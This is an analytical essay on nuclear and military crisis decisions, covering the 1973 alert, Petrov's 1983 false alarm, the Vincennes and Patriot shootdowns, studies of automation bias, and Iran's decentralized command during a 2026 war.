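In 1973 the American officials who acted in the president's absence deliberately escalated because of a false belief about Soviet motives. The crisis faded because Brezhnev, who was fully in charge of his own government, chose not to respond. In the same war, Israel also had a leader present who could quickly end a discussion of escalation. Quandt recounts that on about 8 October Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted the security cabinet to discuss a demonstrative nuclear explosion. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused to let the country's chief nuclear specialist brief them, and the idea reportedly did not come up again.

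Brezhnev could wait because no missile was in the air and his inaction would not set anything off. The Soviet commanders of 1991 could wait for the same reasons, and a general who disliked an order could delay carrying it out. It also helped that rivals agreed on what they most wanted to avoid. Kissinger believed Dobrynin about the observers because neither wanted a war over Egypt. Yazov and the officers who defied him disagreed about who should govern the Soviet Union, but none of them is known to have wanted to use nuclear weapons.

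These three good outcomes are compatible with a high risk of nuclear war. If *f* is the chance that such an episode ends in nuclear war, the chance that three in a row end well is (1 − *f*)³, which is 42% if *f* is one in four and 12.5% if *f* is one in two. A nuclear war might also have left no historians to record it. In that case, the surviving record would contain only good outcomes whatever the value of *f*, and we could not estimate *f* by counting them.

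The objection defeats any argument from the number of successes, but most failures, such as a single stray missile or a brief Soviet-American battle in Sinai, would have left witnesses. The details of how each decision was made also provide evidence that the outcomes do not, and some are alarming. Brezhnev, for example, had to overrule colleagues who wanted to mobilise. Participants' memoirs need particular care because the people who survive a crisis politically get to describe it. The telephone transcripts and Moorer's notes are less flattering to Kissinger than his own account.

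An automated force could keep some of this restraint, since a missile can easily be programmed to stay locked unless it receives a valid code. Judgement about the other side is harder to preserve. If Soviet forces had been set to match any American alert automatically, they would have done what Brezhnev's colleagues recommended before anyone could consider Nixon's state of mind.

Checking that launch codes were genuine would not have stopped Yazov, one of the plotters in the 1991 coup, because his code was genuine. If the launch system had accepted an order from any one of the three briefcases, he could have ordered a launch alone. Requiring Gorbachev's briefcase would have prevented this, but would have made the system unusable after a strike that killed Gorbachev. Requiring any two briefcases would have been a better compromise, but if Moiseyev had joined the coup, he and Yazov could have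 ordered a launch together.

Uncrewed vehicles in Moscow would also have reduced the crowd's influence. In 1991 an assault needed the cooperation of many officers and soldiers, any of whom might have stopped on seeing the people in front of them. With automated vehicles the plotters would have needed only a few operators, whom they could have chosen for loyalty. However, the vehicles might have kept a record of who gave the order, which the plotters had been careful not to leave.

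## Operators facing automated warnings: 1983, 1988 and 2003

An officer who watches for missiles or hostile aircraft has minutes to judge a computer's report, whereas Brezhnev had a night to work out what Nixon's alert meant. Believing a false report could lead the officer to fire on the wrong aircraft or tell his government that a war has begun, and dismissing a true one could leave his side unable to respond in time. Armed forces say such a person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot complete an action without a human decision, and they often treat this as the main protection against error.

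### The false attack of 26 September 1983

Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes' warning. Satellites that detected the missiles leaving their silos could double that. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the satellite system, Oko ("eye"), went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov knew the system well because he spent most of his time adjusting its software. He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at its control centre near Moscow. He was in command there shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when the system reported an American missile launch.

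*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably went wrong. Nine satellites took turns watching the American missile fields with infrared sensors, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. They viewed the fields almost sideways, along the edge of the earth, so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night the satellite on duty, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line. High clouds over Montana, above most of the absorbing air, could have reflected sunlight directly into the sensor. This is an inference, but it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision the next year to assign a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from another angle.

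In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a siren and a red screen with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Four more launches followed, and the display changed to "missile strike". According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the alert mainly because he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and operators monitoring by other means saw nothing. The alert looked too good to him because it had passed 28 or 29 checks so quickly.

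None of these reasons was conclusive. The radars could not have seen real missiles for the first quarter of an hour, so their silence meant little at first. An attacker who wanted only to kill the Soviet leadership might have used very few missiles. A calculation that Petrov did not make supports him better. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given night, and *f* the chance of a false alarm of this kind on a night without one. If the system never misses a real attack, then after an alarm

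chance that the attack is real ≈ *p* / (*p* + *f*).

If, to use invented numbers, an attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance each night and Oko raised such an alarm once in 1,000 nights, the alarm had about a 1% chance of being true. Petrov later put the odds at 50-50, which would require false alarms to be as rare as nuclear attacks. Oko had been in service for less than a year, so nobody could have known that its false alarms were that rare. The "highest" rating did not help, because it described how closely the signal matched the program's criteria for a launch, and sunlight that the designers had not foreseen matched them very closely.

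The more plausible of the BBC's two versions is that Petrov telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. In the other, he decided not to report the launches, and popular accounts likewise hold that he prevented a war by keeping the warning to himself. But the computers sent an alarm of this size up the chain automatically, and Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's own account that the General Staff was calling him for more information. He could tell his superiors whether he believed the alarm, but he could not block it and had no authority to launch anything. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above his post, and each could have reached its own view before the matter came to the political leaders.

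How those leaders would have responded to a confirmed alarm depends on Soviet plans, about which Blair and Podvig disagree. If Blair is right that the Soviet Union had adopted launch on warning, Petrov's judgement may have mattered a great deal. If Podvig is right, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command that made a launch possible, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov did not know how his superiors would react, and his judgement was sound in either case.

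According to RFE/RL, Petrov's superiors praised him at first, and he said they promised him a reward, but they later reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to blame human error because otherwise they would have to admit that someone had rushed a flawed system into service. Any colleague who heard about this had a reason to pass the next alarm to superiors without comment.

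### A sick leader who expected an attack

Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader that autumn, was gravely ill with diabetes and failing kidneys. At his last public appearances, in mid-August, his hands trembled and he struggled to get out of a chair, according to Time's *The Soviets*. Time's *Andropov misses a big rally* reported that when he missed a major rally in November, a party spokesman said he had a severe cold. After his death in February 1984, the magazine wrote that he had remained mentally alert and able to conduct business from his bed. That may be true, but the claim probably came from Soviet sources, and Soviet officials had passed off his kidney disease as a cold in November.

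Andropov was also readier than his predecessors to believe in a surprise attack. Dobrynin, the ambassador who had dealt with Kissinger in 1973, served under five general secretaries and thought Andropov was probably the only one who believed that an attack might come at any moment, according to his memoirs, cited by the National Security Archive (2018). As head of the KGB in 1981, Andropov had told his officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting operation, RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), gave KGB stations abroad a list of signs to look for. Some were sensible, such as activity at missile depots, but others, such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the behaviour of church leaders, would have been very weak evidence of an attack. Officers had to report on some of the signs at least once a fortnight.

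People produced these false warnings without a computer. Officers given a checklist fixed in advance look for whatever is on it, and those who must file a report every two weeks will usually find something to include. The leader who ordered the list then receives repeated reports of the danger he asked about. Andropov did sometimes express doubt. He told East Germany's minister of state security that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one, and added, "Maybe I am wrong."

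He worried about accidents too. In January 1983 he told a West German politician that the person at the nuclear button could be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict". He added that the Pershing II missiles NATO planned to station in Europe would arrive in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles from America. His own orders made other accidents more likely. That spring, after American naval aircraft had probably flown over islands the Soviet Union claimed, he ordered his forces to shoot down any future intruders. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board.

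In November NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about how close it came to causing a war. The National Security Archive thinks the danger was real. Viktor Yesin, the retired general who later spoke about Perimeter, recalled that his own and other nuclear forces went on combat alert while the chief of the General Staff monitored the exercise constantly. British and American intelligence also recorded that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them. But Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYaN was far from operational at the time and that the Warsaw Pact watched the exercise calmly.

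The two positions differ less than they seem to. The archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, and a general staff can raise readiness as a precaution without expecting an attack. The weakest evidence for a scare is a warning from the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for war. He published it in *Pravda* days before the new American missiles arrived, when he had good reason to make NATO look reckless. Yesin's memory of the alert is better evidence, although he gave the interview decades later.

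Even on Miles's account, it was fortunate that Petrov's alarm came about six weeks before the Able Archer exercise rather than during it. Some forces were already on alert in the week of the exercise, so the officers above Petrov would have found a warning of five launches easier to believe.

The Soviet government did not tell ordinary people about any of this, so they had no part in it, and Petrov kept silent about the false alarm for ten years. But people were still frightened. KGB officers who gave talks in Ukraine collected questions from their audiences, and people in several cities asked whether a third world war was possible and whether a collision with the United States was inevitable.

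### A correct display and a wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and controls the weapons used against them. Navy investigators found from the system's recordings that the airliner had been climbing along a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, although crew members had reported a fighter descending towards the ship.

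*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the 1988 case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable. It says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. This slightly overstates what Aegis did. The system supplied a height, a speed and a transponder code, from which the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. The data were correct and the crew misinterpreted them, but people who expect an attack can misread a number without distrusting the computer that displays it.

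Automating the decision to fire would not necessarily have saved the airliner, because the outcome would have depended on rules that somebody had chosen in peacetime. A program that held fire on any climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code would have spared it, but one that fired on any unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and did not respond to radio warnings would have shot it down, as the crew did.

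### Consent without understanding

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can run in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the crew stop it, or in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person approves each engagement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile homing on its radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

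*Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, says that people were "in the loop" in both 1988 and 2003, but that automation had contributed to their not understanding how the system was working. They were in a much worse position than Petrov, who had helped to write the software, could ask other operators what they saw, and had no set time limit for deciding. A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it has seconds to decide, and most of what it knows about the target comes from the system awaiting approval to fire. A human formally makes the decision, but it adds almost no new information.

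After the second shootdown, the US military in effect took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Commanders had relied on the system too much, and then could not use it against real missiles. Unlike Patriot, which commanders could switch off, the two pieces of malware that CNAS contrasts could not be recalled once they had spread. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries, but its designers' safeguards prevented damage elsewhere. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage worldwide.

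Keeping a person in the decision therefore had a different effect each time. Petrov caught the machine's error, the crew of the Vincennes misinterpreted correct data, and the Patriot crews mostly acted on the machine's mistake. The operators differed less in their formal right to refuse than in whether they had time, a second source of information, and some idea of how the system could fail.

### Testing cadets with aircraft silhouettes

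Famous disasters cannot show how often people trust a machine too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues tried to measure both in experiments they ran before American commanders used AI software to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had been tested in a 2022 survey. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

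Each person had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which they had either seven or ten seconds to look at a partly obscured picture. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

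The study measured over-reliance by counting the rounds in which a respondent switched to a wrong answer that the algorithm had recommended. It included only the easier rounds, in which anyone could have checked the answer against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with a switch to the algorithm's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting the algorithm's right answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |
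| Estimated chance of switching when the algorithm was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful, because it leaves out the rounds in which the algorithm was right and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often. They also, rightly, changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to them.

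The figures for rejecting good advice look much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the respondent's first answer. But their totals, 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets, almost exactly match the total number of easy rounds with algorithmic advice that each group should have played. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which respondents answered correctly, the algorithm agreed, and they kept their answer. If so, these numbers do not support the conclusion that both groups were more likely to distrust the algorithm than to over-trust it.

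The over-reliance result also has limits. The public scored about as well in practice as they would have by guessing, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment only partly accounts for this. The researchers attribute the difference between the cadets and the public partly to West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, but knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict over-reliance. Something else about the cadets may explain the difference, such as selection or motivation to do well in a military task.

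Cadets have also never commanded anyone in combat. They spent about 12 minutes at a screen for a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody would have died if they were wrong. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing because the machine gave no warning. It also did not include a superior or a written procedure instructing people to trust the system, which Kahn and colleagues recognise as a separate risk. A review they cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate. Operators of a good system would therefore be especially likely to miss its rare failures, and a ten-round test is too short for people to form a habit of relying on the system.

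### Officers' trust in AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied older and more senior people. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services draw their generals and admirals. Most were aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a powerful enemy, and rated how far they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and the rules that governed it. With enough ratings, a researcher can estimate how much each feature affects trust on its own.

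Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most, with average trust falling to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 for systems that killed the most civilians. Officers trusted fully autonomous systems less (0.59) than those that shared control with a person (0.68), and the drop was sharper when the autonomous system carried out strikes. Precision and international regulation both raised trust. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no difference, which is slightly reassuring because fear of falling behind is a common argument for automating quickly.

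Lushenko concludes that officers do not simply defer to machines, but a survey of attitudes cannot show whether the same officers would notice a wrong recommendation at four in the morning. The study is also weaker evidence about strategic decisions than its title suggests. The officers rated a technology that the army used in the field, and did not advise a president on whether to escalate or stop. Lushenko argues that their attitudes probably carry over, because their job is to connect battlefield operations to strategic aims, but he accepts that others could test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. The officers also preferred shared control, but having people in the loop does not guarantee it, as the Patriot batteries showed.

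### What reaches the leader

Political leaders rarely see sensor readings. They hear summaries that have passed through several people, and doubt tends to get lost along the way. Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but he told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. If he had been slightly less sceptical, he might have confirmed the attack just as firmly, and the duty officer who took the report could not have known how unsure he was.

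It also takes time to confirm that a warning is false. Petrov knew he was right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded. A missile from Montana takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a leader who waited that long would have had about seven minutes left to decide and get an order through. Rules that require human judgment over the use of force do not by themselves give leaders that time.

The best safeguard on record is access to the original data. In 1979 someone at an American warning centre mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack. The displays showed what a real attack would have looked like, so operators could not have detected the error from the displays alone. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, American leaders discovered the mistake when they followed standard procedure and checked the raw data from the warning satellites, which showed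 no launches. This check works only if the error has not affected the raw data. In Petrov's case the satellite data were wrong, and only a different sensor could have revealed the error.

In 1988 officials in Washington received the crew's mistaken account only after the missiles had hit. On the day of the shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, told reporters that the aircraft had been outside its air corridor and descending, and President Reagan said the ship had taken proper defensive action. Recordings aboard the Vincennes contradicted Crowe, but the navy did not publish its investigators' findings until August.

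## Iran in 2026: armed forces after the death of the leadership

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of his most senior commanders. For more than five weeks afterwards, Iranian forces kept firing missiles and drones at Israel and at neighbouring states that had lobbied for peace talks. A week into the war, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said the armed forces had acted on their own because their commanders were dead. Either somebody had chosen to widen the war, or Pezeshkian was right and nobody in Tehran could have kept it within limits at that point. The crews who shot down the wrong aircraft in 1988 and 2003, by contrast, still had superiors who could change their orders.

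### Authority for 31 provinces

Mohammad Ali Jafari, a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, developed mosaic defence after the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. The Guard announced the concept in 2005, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Jafari became the Guard's commander in 2007 and divided it into 31 provincial corps in September 2008. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) explains that each corps could fight in its own zone without authorization from the centre. Each also had its own headquarters and chain of command, so it could keep fighting after neighbouring provinces had fallen.

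Jafari was planning for an invasion. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes mosaic defence as decentralizing the Guard's ground forces and spreading units through towns and cities to fight as guerrillas. These units were also well placed to crush protests, and Jafari used them for that too. Ambushing American columns inside Iran does not require a provincial commander to fire missiles at Kuwait. But Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, write that Iran had learned from its war with Iraq in the 1980s that units fought better if they could launch missiles and rockets without senior approval.

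Iran already had the doctrine in June 2025, when Israel killed many of its commanders at the start of a twelve-day war, but seems to have made little use of it. Its missile salvos became weaker and less coordinated during the war. Carvalho and Rego accept that the loss of launchers may explain this, but they think the loss of generals also mattered, and that Iran prepared afterwards to fight without them. Someone in Iran could still stop the firing in 2025, since Iran fired its last salvo minutes before the ceasefire of 24 June.

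Iran also named up to three successors in advance for each senior post, according to *Iran* (Mahroug, 2026), a study of the wartime government by a historian of the Guard. The successors were meant to restore command after a death, and the provincial commanders had authority to act until a successor could reach the forces.

According to Modern Diplomacy, Michael Connell of the American research organisation CNA had warned in an analysis for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) that decentralization could lead to unintended escalation, particularly in the Persian Gulf. USIP's *Iran's Military Doctrine* traces Iran's way of fighting at sea to the attacks on tankers of 1984–88, in which Iran used speedboats, mines, aircraft and missiles fired from the shore. This way of fighting makes Connell's concern easy to understand, because a speedboat captain can start a battle with a foreign warship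 before Tehran knows the two have met.

Mosaic defence delegates authority to people, but the weapons are partly automated. Iran's ballistic missiles and one-way attack drones mostly fly to coordinates that a crew enters before launch, and a slow drone may still be in the air hours after a government has agreed to stop. But a person has to decide to launch the next one, so preset flight paths cannot explain five weeks of firing, though they may explain some of the places that Iran hit. Experts quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* listed uncoordinated launches and navigation errors among the likely causes of unintended escalation. It is unclear how many missiles and drones went astray because of such errors.

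### From the first strikes to the April ceasefire

Under Iran's constitution, the supreme leader commands the armed forces and declares war and peace. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he relies on the General Staff to set military policy and on the Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters, often called the joint command, to run wartime operations. The attacks of 28 February killed the leader, the defence minister, the chief of staff and the Guard's commander, Mohammad Pakpour, as The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* reported.

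An interim council of three took over, as the constitution provides. Its members were Pezeshkian, the judiciary chief Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, and Alireza Arafi, a senior cleric. The Supreme National Security Council, under its secretary, Ali Larijani, coordinated the war. Barbara Slavin, an Iran specialist at the Stimson Center, wrote in the first days that Khamenei appeared to have agreed to this arrangement before the war. Members of both councils soon appeared on television, and Ahmad Vahidi quickly became the Guard's new commander.

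On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. In a post the same day, reproduced by To Vima, he wrote that mosaic defence "enables us to decide when—and how—war will end". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a government whose units are isolated cannot easily decide when they stop. The interview suited neighbouring states that wanted an explanation for the Iranian missiles hitting them, while the post was better suited to impressing Washington.

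Turkey, a NATO member, intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on 4 March. The next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport in Nakhchivan, an Azerbaijani territory on Iran's northern border. RFE/RL noted that the head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks in unusually direct terms.

On 7 March Pezeshkian apologised on state television to the neighbouring countries that Iran had struck. He said the interim council had ordered the forces to stop attacking those countries unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports that he said the forces had until then been operating under something like "fire at will" authority. With their commanders dead, he said, they had done whatever they thought necessary to defend the country.

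Within hours, Pezeshkian issued a second statement that left out the apology and claimed that Iran had not attacked its neighbours at all (Stephen N R, *Iran president’s apology sparks backlash from hardliners*). The joint command also denied attacking neighbouring states, but said that American and Israeli bases across the region would remain primary targets. Mohseni-Ejei, who sat on the council that had supposedly ordered the halt, said that some countries in the region were "openly and secretly in the hands of the enemy" and that severe attacks would continue. The attacks continued over that weekend, when a drone set fire to fuel tanks at Kuwait's airport, another damaged a desalination plant in Bahrain, Saudi Arabia shot down 33 drones, and Qatar reported 12 incoming missiles.

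On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba, with 25 votes against. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Vahidi, Jafari and other Guard figures had reportedly pressed members to choose him, in some cases by threatening their families. The strike that killed his father had reportedly wounded Mojtaba too, and he did not appear in public.

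Israel killed Larijani around 17 March. By then, the American military had counted more than 300 Iranian attacks on 12 countries in two weeks, according to *Is Iran's regime at a breaking point?* (Farhadi, 2026). A ceasefire began on 8 April.

### Halts, a memorandum and more fighting

Iran did not fire missiles at Israel again for two months, until 7 June, when it responded to Israeli attacks on Beirut. Israel then bombed western and central Iran. CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy* had treated the war in Lebanon as an offshoot following its own course, but this time it led Iran and Israel to attack each other again. On 8 June Iran's joint command announced that it was ending its operations against Israel and warned that it would respond to further attacks on Lebanon. *Iran Halts Strikes on Israel, Warns of Forceful Response* (Hilotin, Borbon and colleagues, 2026) records that Iraq reopened its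 airspace that afternoon, ending a closure that had begun the evening before and was due to last 72 hours. Iraq's aviation authority evidently believed the joint command, whereas in March the Gulf states had no time to find out whether they could believe the president.

Later in June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding. Pezeshkian signed for Iran, but Mahroug writes that the supreme leader had authorised it, and that the next day the Supreme National Security Council only announced the technical arrangements for shipping. The memorandum gave the parties 60 days, which they could extend, to reach a final deal on Iran's nuclear programme and American sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*.

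On 25 June an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Several days of strikes and counterstrikes followed, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). An American official then announced that both governments would stop their attacks, meet again and let ships pass safely, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*.

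This truce lasted about two weeks. Araghchi met Omani officials in Muscat on Saturday 11 July to discuss the security of the strait. Hilotin (2026), in *Iran's chain-of-command in chaos?*, noted that within a day there were reports of Iranian strikes on targets in Oman, one of the mediators between Iran and the United States. Early on Sunday the United States had bombed Iran in response to an attack on a container ship in the strait. The strikes in Oman may have been a response to that bombing and unrelated to the talks. Without knowing their exact time and target, nobody can infer from the dates alone that the Guard was following a different policy from the foreign minister, or that a commander was defying the government.

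In August Mojtaba Khamenei began to repair the chain of command. *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* (Sharifi) reports six military appointments in 48 hours. Khamenei formalized Vahidi's appointment. Ali Abdollahi, who already led the joint command, became chief of the General Staff, with instructions to merge the two bodies and speed up decisions. Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guard from 1981 to 1997, became the leader's representative on the Supreme National Security Council and then its secretary. Iran did not withdraw the provinces' authority to fight on their own.

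In early December the two sides were still deadlocked. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes an American blockade of Iranian ports, demands by Iran that ships coordinate their passage with its armed forces, and American escorts for ships that refused. Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying messages. A Bulgarian news report from late November, *Вашингтон и Доха търсят изход от задънената улица в преговорите с Иран*, says that the two sides were also still striking each other occasionally.

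### Who widened the war?

There are three main explanations for Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Commanders may have acted without central control. The Guard's leaders may have controlled the escalation while civilian politicians did not. Or the leadership as a whole may have chosen to escalate and then used the confusion as an excuse.

Pezeshkian and Araghchi both said that units had acted alone, which suggests a loss of control. They were in a position to know, but they also had a motive to say so even if it was untrue, because Iran needed the Gulf states for trade and mediation, and a dead commander was easy to blame. The missile over Turkey and the drones in Nakhchivan are better evidence, because Iran had little to gain from provoking NATO, and a government that attacks neighbours to put pressure on them would normally want them to know who did it. But a missile can go astray whether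 a headquarters or a provincial commander ordered its launch, so even these cases point more clearly to an accident than to a breakdown of command.

The volume of Iran's fire does not by itself show whether its forces were still under central command. Sascha Bruchmann, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told RFE/RL that the large barrages implied a command system that was still working. Colin Clarke, of the Soufan Center, expected isolated units to have less effect because they could not mass their fire. On that reasoning, hundreds of launches at several countries in the same few days suggest that somebody was coordinating them. But standing orders can produce the same pattern. If 31 commanders all have orders to hit American bases in the Gulf once the capital is under attack, they will all fire on the same day without speaking to each other.

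It is doubtful that anyone with authority over the launchers ordered the forces to stop after the apology, so the strikes that followed are weak evidence that nobody could stop them. The joint command publicly promised more attacks on American bases in the region, and a member of the interim council supported it. A missile crew that kept firing on 8 March was obeying its military superiors. Slow communications could also explain attacks that continued for a few hours, or perhaps a day or two, after an order to stop, but not attacks that continued for another month.

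The record of halts is the best test of who controlled the forces.

| Date in 2026 | What was to stop | Who announced it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Strikes on neighbours | The president, in the interim council's name | The strikes continued and he withdrew the apology |
| 8 April | The war as a whole | The United States, as broker | Iran fired no missiles at Israel for two months |
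| 8 June | Strikes on Israel | Iran's joint command | Iraq reopened its airspace the same day |
| About 28 June | Strikes between Iran and the United States | An American official, for both governments | Fighting resumed by 12 July |

The forces seem to have obeyed when the joint command announced a halt, but they did not when the president announced one against the command's wishes. This favours the view that the Guard's leaders were in control throughout, but control may instead have been poor at first and adequate later. In March the new commanders had been in their posts for about a week, and by June they had had three months to restore communications. Either way, the halts make it very unlikely that Iranian units were still beyond control by the summer, so someone senior probably approved, or at least tolerated, the attack on the cargo ship in late June.

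Other evidence points to the Guard. Mahroug writes that Mohseni-Ejei and Vahidi each brought the president into line after his apology. The Institute for the Study of War says Vahidi oversaw the missile and drone attacks, opposed compromise with the United States, and probably helped recall Iran's negotiators from Islamabad in April because they had reportedly exceeded their instructions. At the end of May, Iran International, a broadcaster that opposes the government, cited anonymous sources who said Pezeshkian had tried to resign because he was excluded from decisions. A news agency close to the Guard denied it. Much of what outsiders know about Vahidi's influence comes from such sources, and Iran's opponents have an interest in portraying the president as powerless and the Guard as all-powerful.

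The president was isolated, but the dispute was not simply between civilians who backed him and Guard officers who opposed a deal. Mohseni-Ejei, who defended the attacks, is a cleric and a judge. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, who led the negotiations with Washington, is the speaker of parliament but spent much of his career in the Guard and once commanded its air force. In June, hardliners accused him of giving up the Strait of Hormuz in return for service fees.

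According to a Stimson Center analysis, the attacks were deliberate, though Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, had said on 10 March that the Guard was "flailing recklessly". On this account, Iran was following what Thomas Schelling called a risk strategy, in which a government makes a crisis more dangerous for everyone so that its opponent will back down first. Attacks on airports, ports and oil installations raised the economic cost of the war for the Gulf states and the wider world, and those who bore it could press Washington to stop. Iran's later conduct supports this. According to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*, the elder Khamenei had refrained from disrupting trade through the strait, while his successors tolerated its closure for months. They did so after they had regained control of their forces.

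However, a risk strategy does not need tight control and may work better without it. Leaders who tell provincial commanders to fight on without them, and let the enemy know it, resemble Schelling's driver who throws away the steering wheel. In that case, Iran's leaders would have decided before 28 February to accept stray or excessive attacks, even if a local commander chose the particular hotel or airport.

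The idea that the leadership agreed to use the confusion as an excuse is weaker. If the excuse had been agreed, Pezeshkian's colleagues would have let his statement stand, since it did them no harm and might have calmed the Gulf states. But they made him withdraw it within hours, and the joint command denied that Iran had attacked its neighbours at all, instead of blaming rogue units. The president probably believed some of what he said and hoped the rest would help.

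The most likely account combines parts of all three explanations. Before the war, Iran's leaders decided to answer an attack on Tehran by striking countries that hosted American forces, and they gave instructions that would remain in force if they were killed. In the first days, local commanders carried out those instructions with little supervision and probably made some serious mistakes. From about the second week, the Guard's surviving leaders could have stopped the attacks on the Gulf states but chose not to. The attacks were mostly deliberate escalation, though the missile over Turkey was probably accidental.

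Mosaic defence may also receive more credit than it deserves. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) observes that within a year the idea went from a footnote in specialist studies to a widely cited explanation for how Iran kept fighting. Iran also had underground missile stores, successors ready for its dead commanders, and an enemy that did not invade. Any of these would have helped even a fully centralised force keep firing.

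### The Iranian public

Nationwide protests began in December 2025, and in January the government ended them by shooting large numbers of people. Hindustan Times puts the dead at "thousands", while the Institute for the Study of War says tens of thousands were killed in a few days. In November Donald Trump claimed that Iran had killed 75,000 protesters over eight months, a period that does not include January. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) reports his figure without confirming it.

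When the war began, Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Scattered celebrations followed Khamenei's death, but there was no uprising. Slavin found no reports of significant defections from the security forces and no sign of a united opposition inside the country. The authorities threatened harsh punishment for new protests and restricted internet access to stop people from organising. The restrictions also made it harder to find out what Iranians thought, and for Iranians to learn whether others shared their views.

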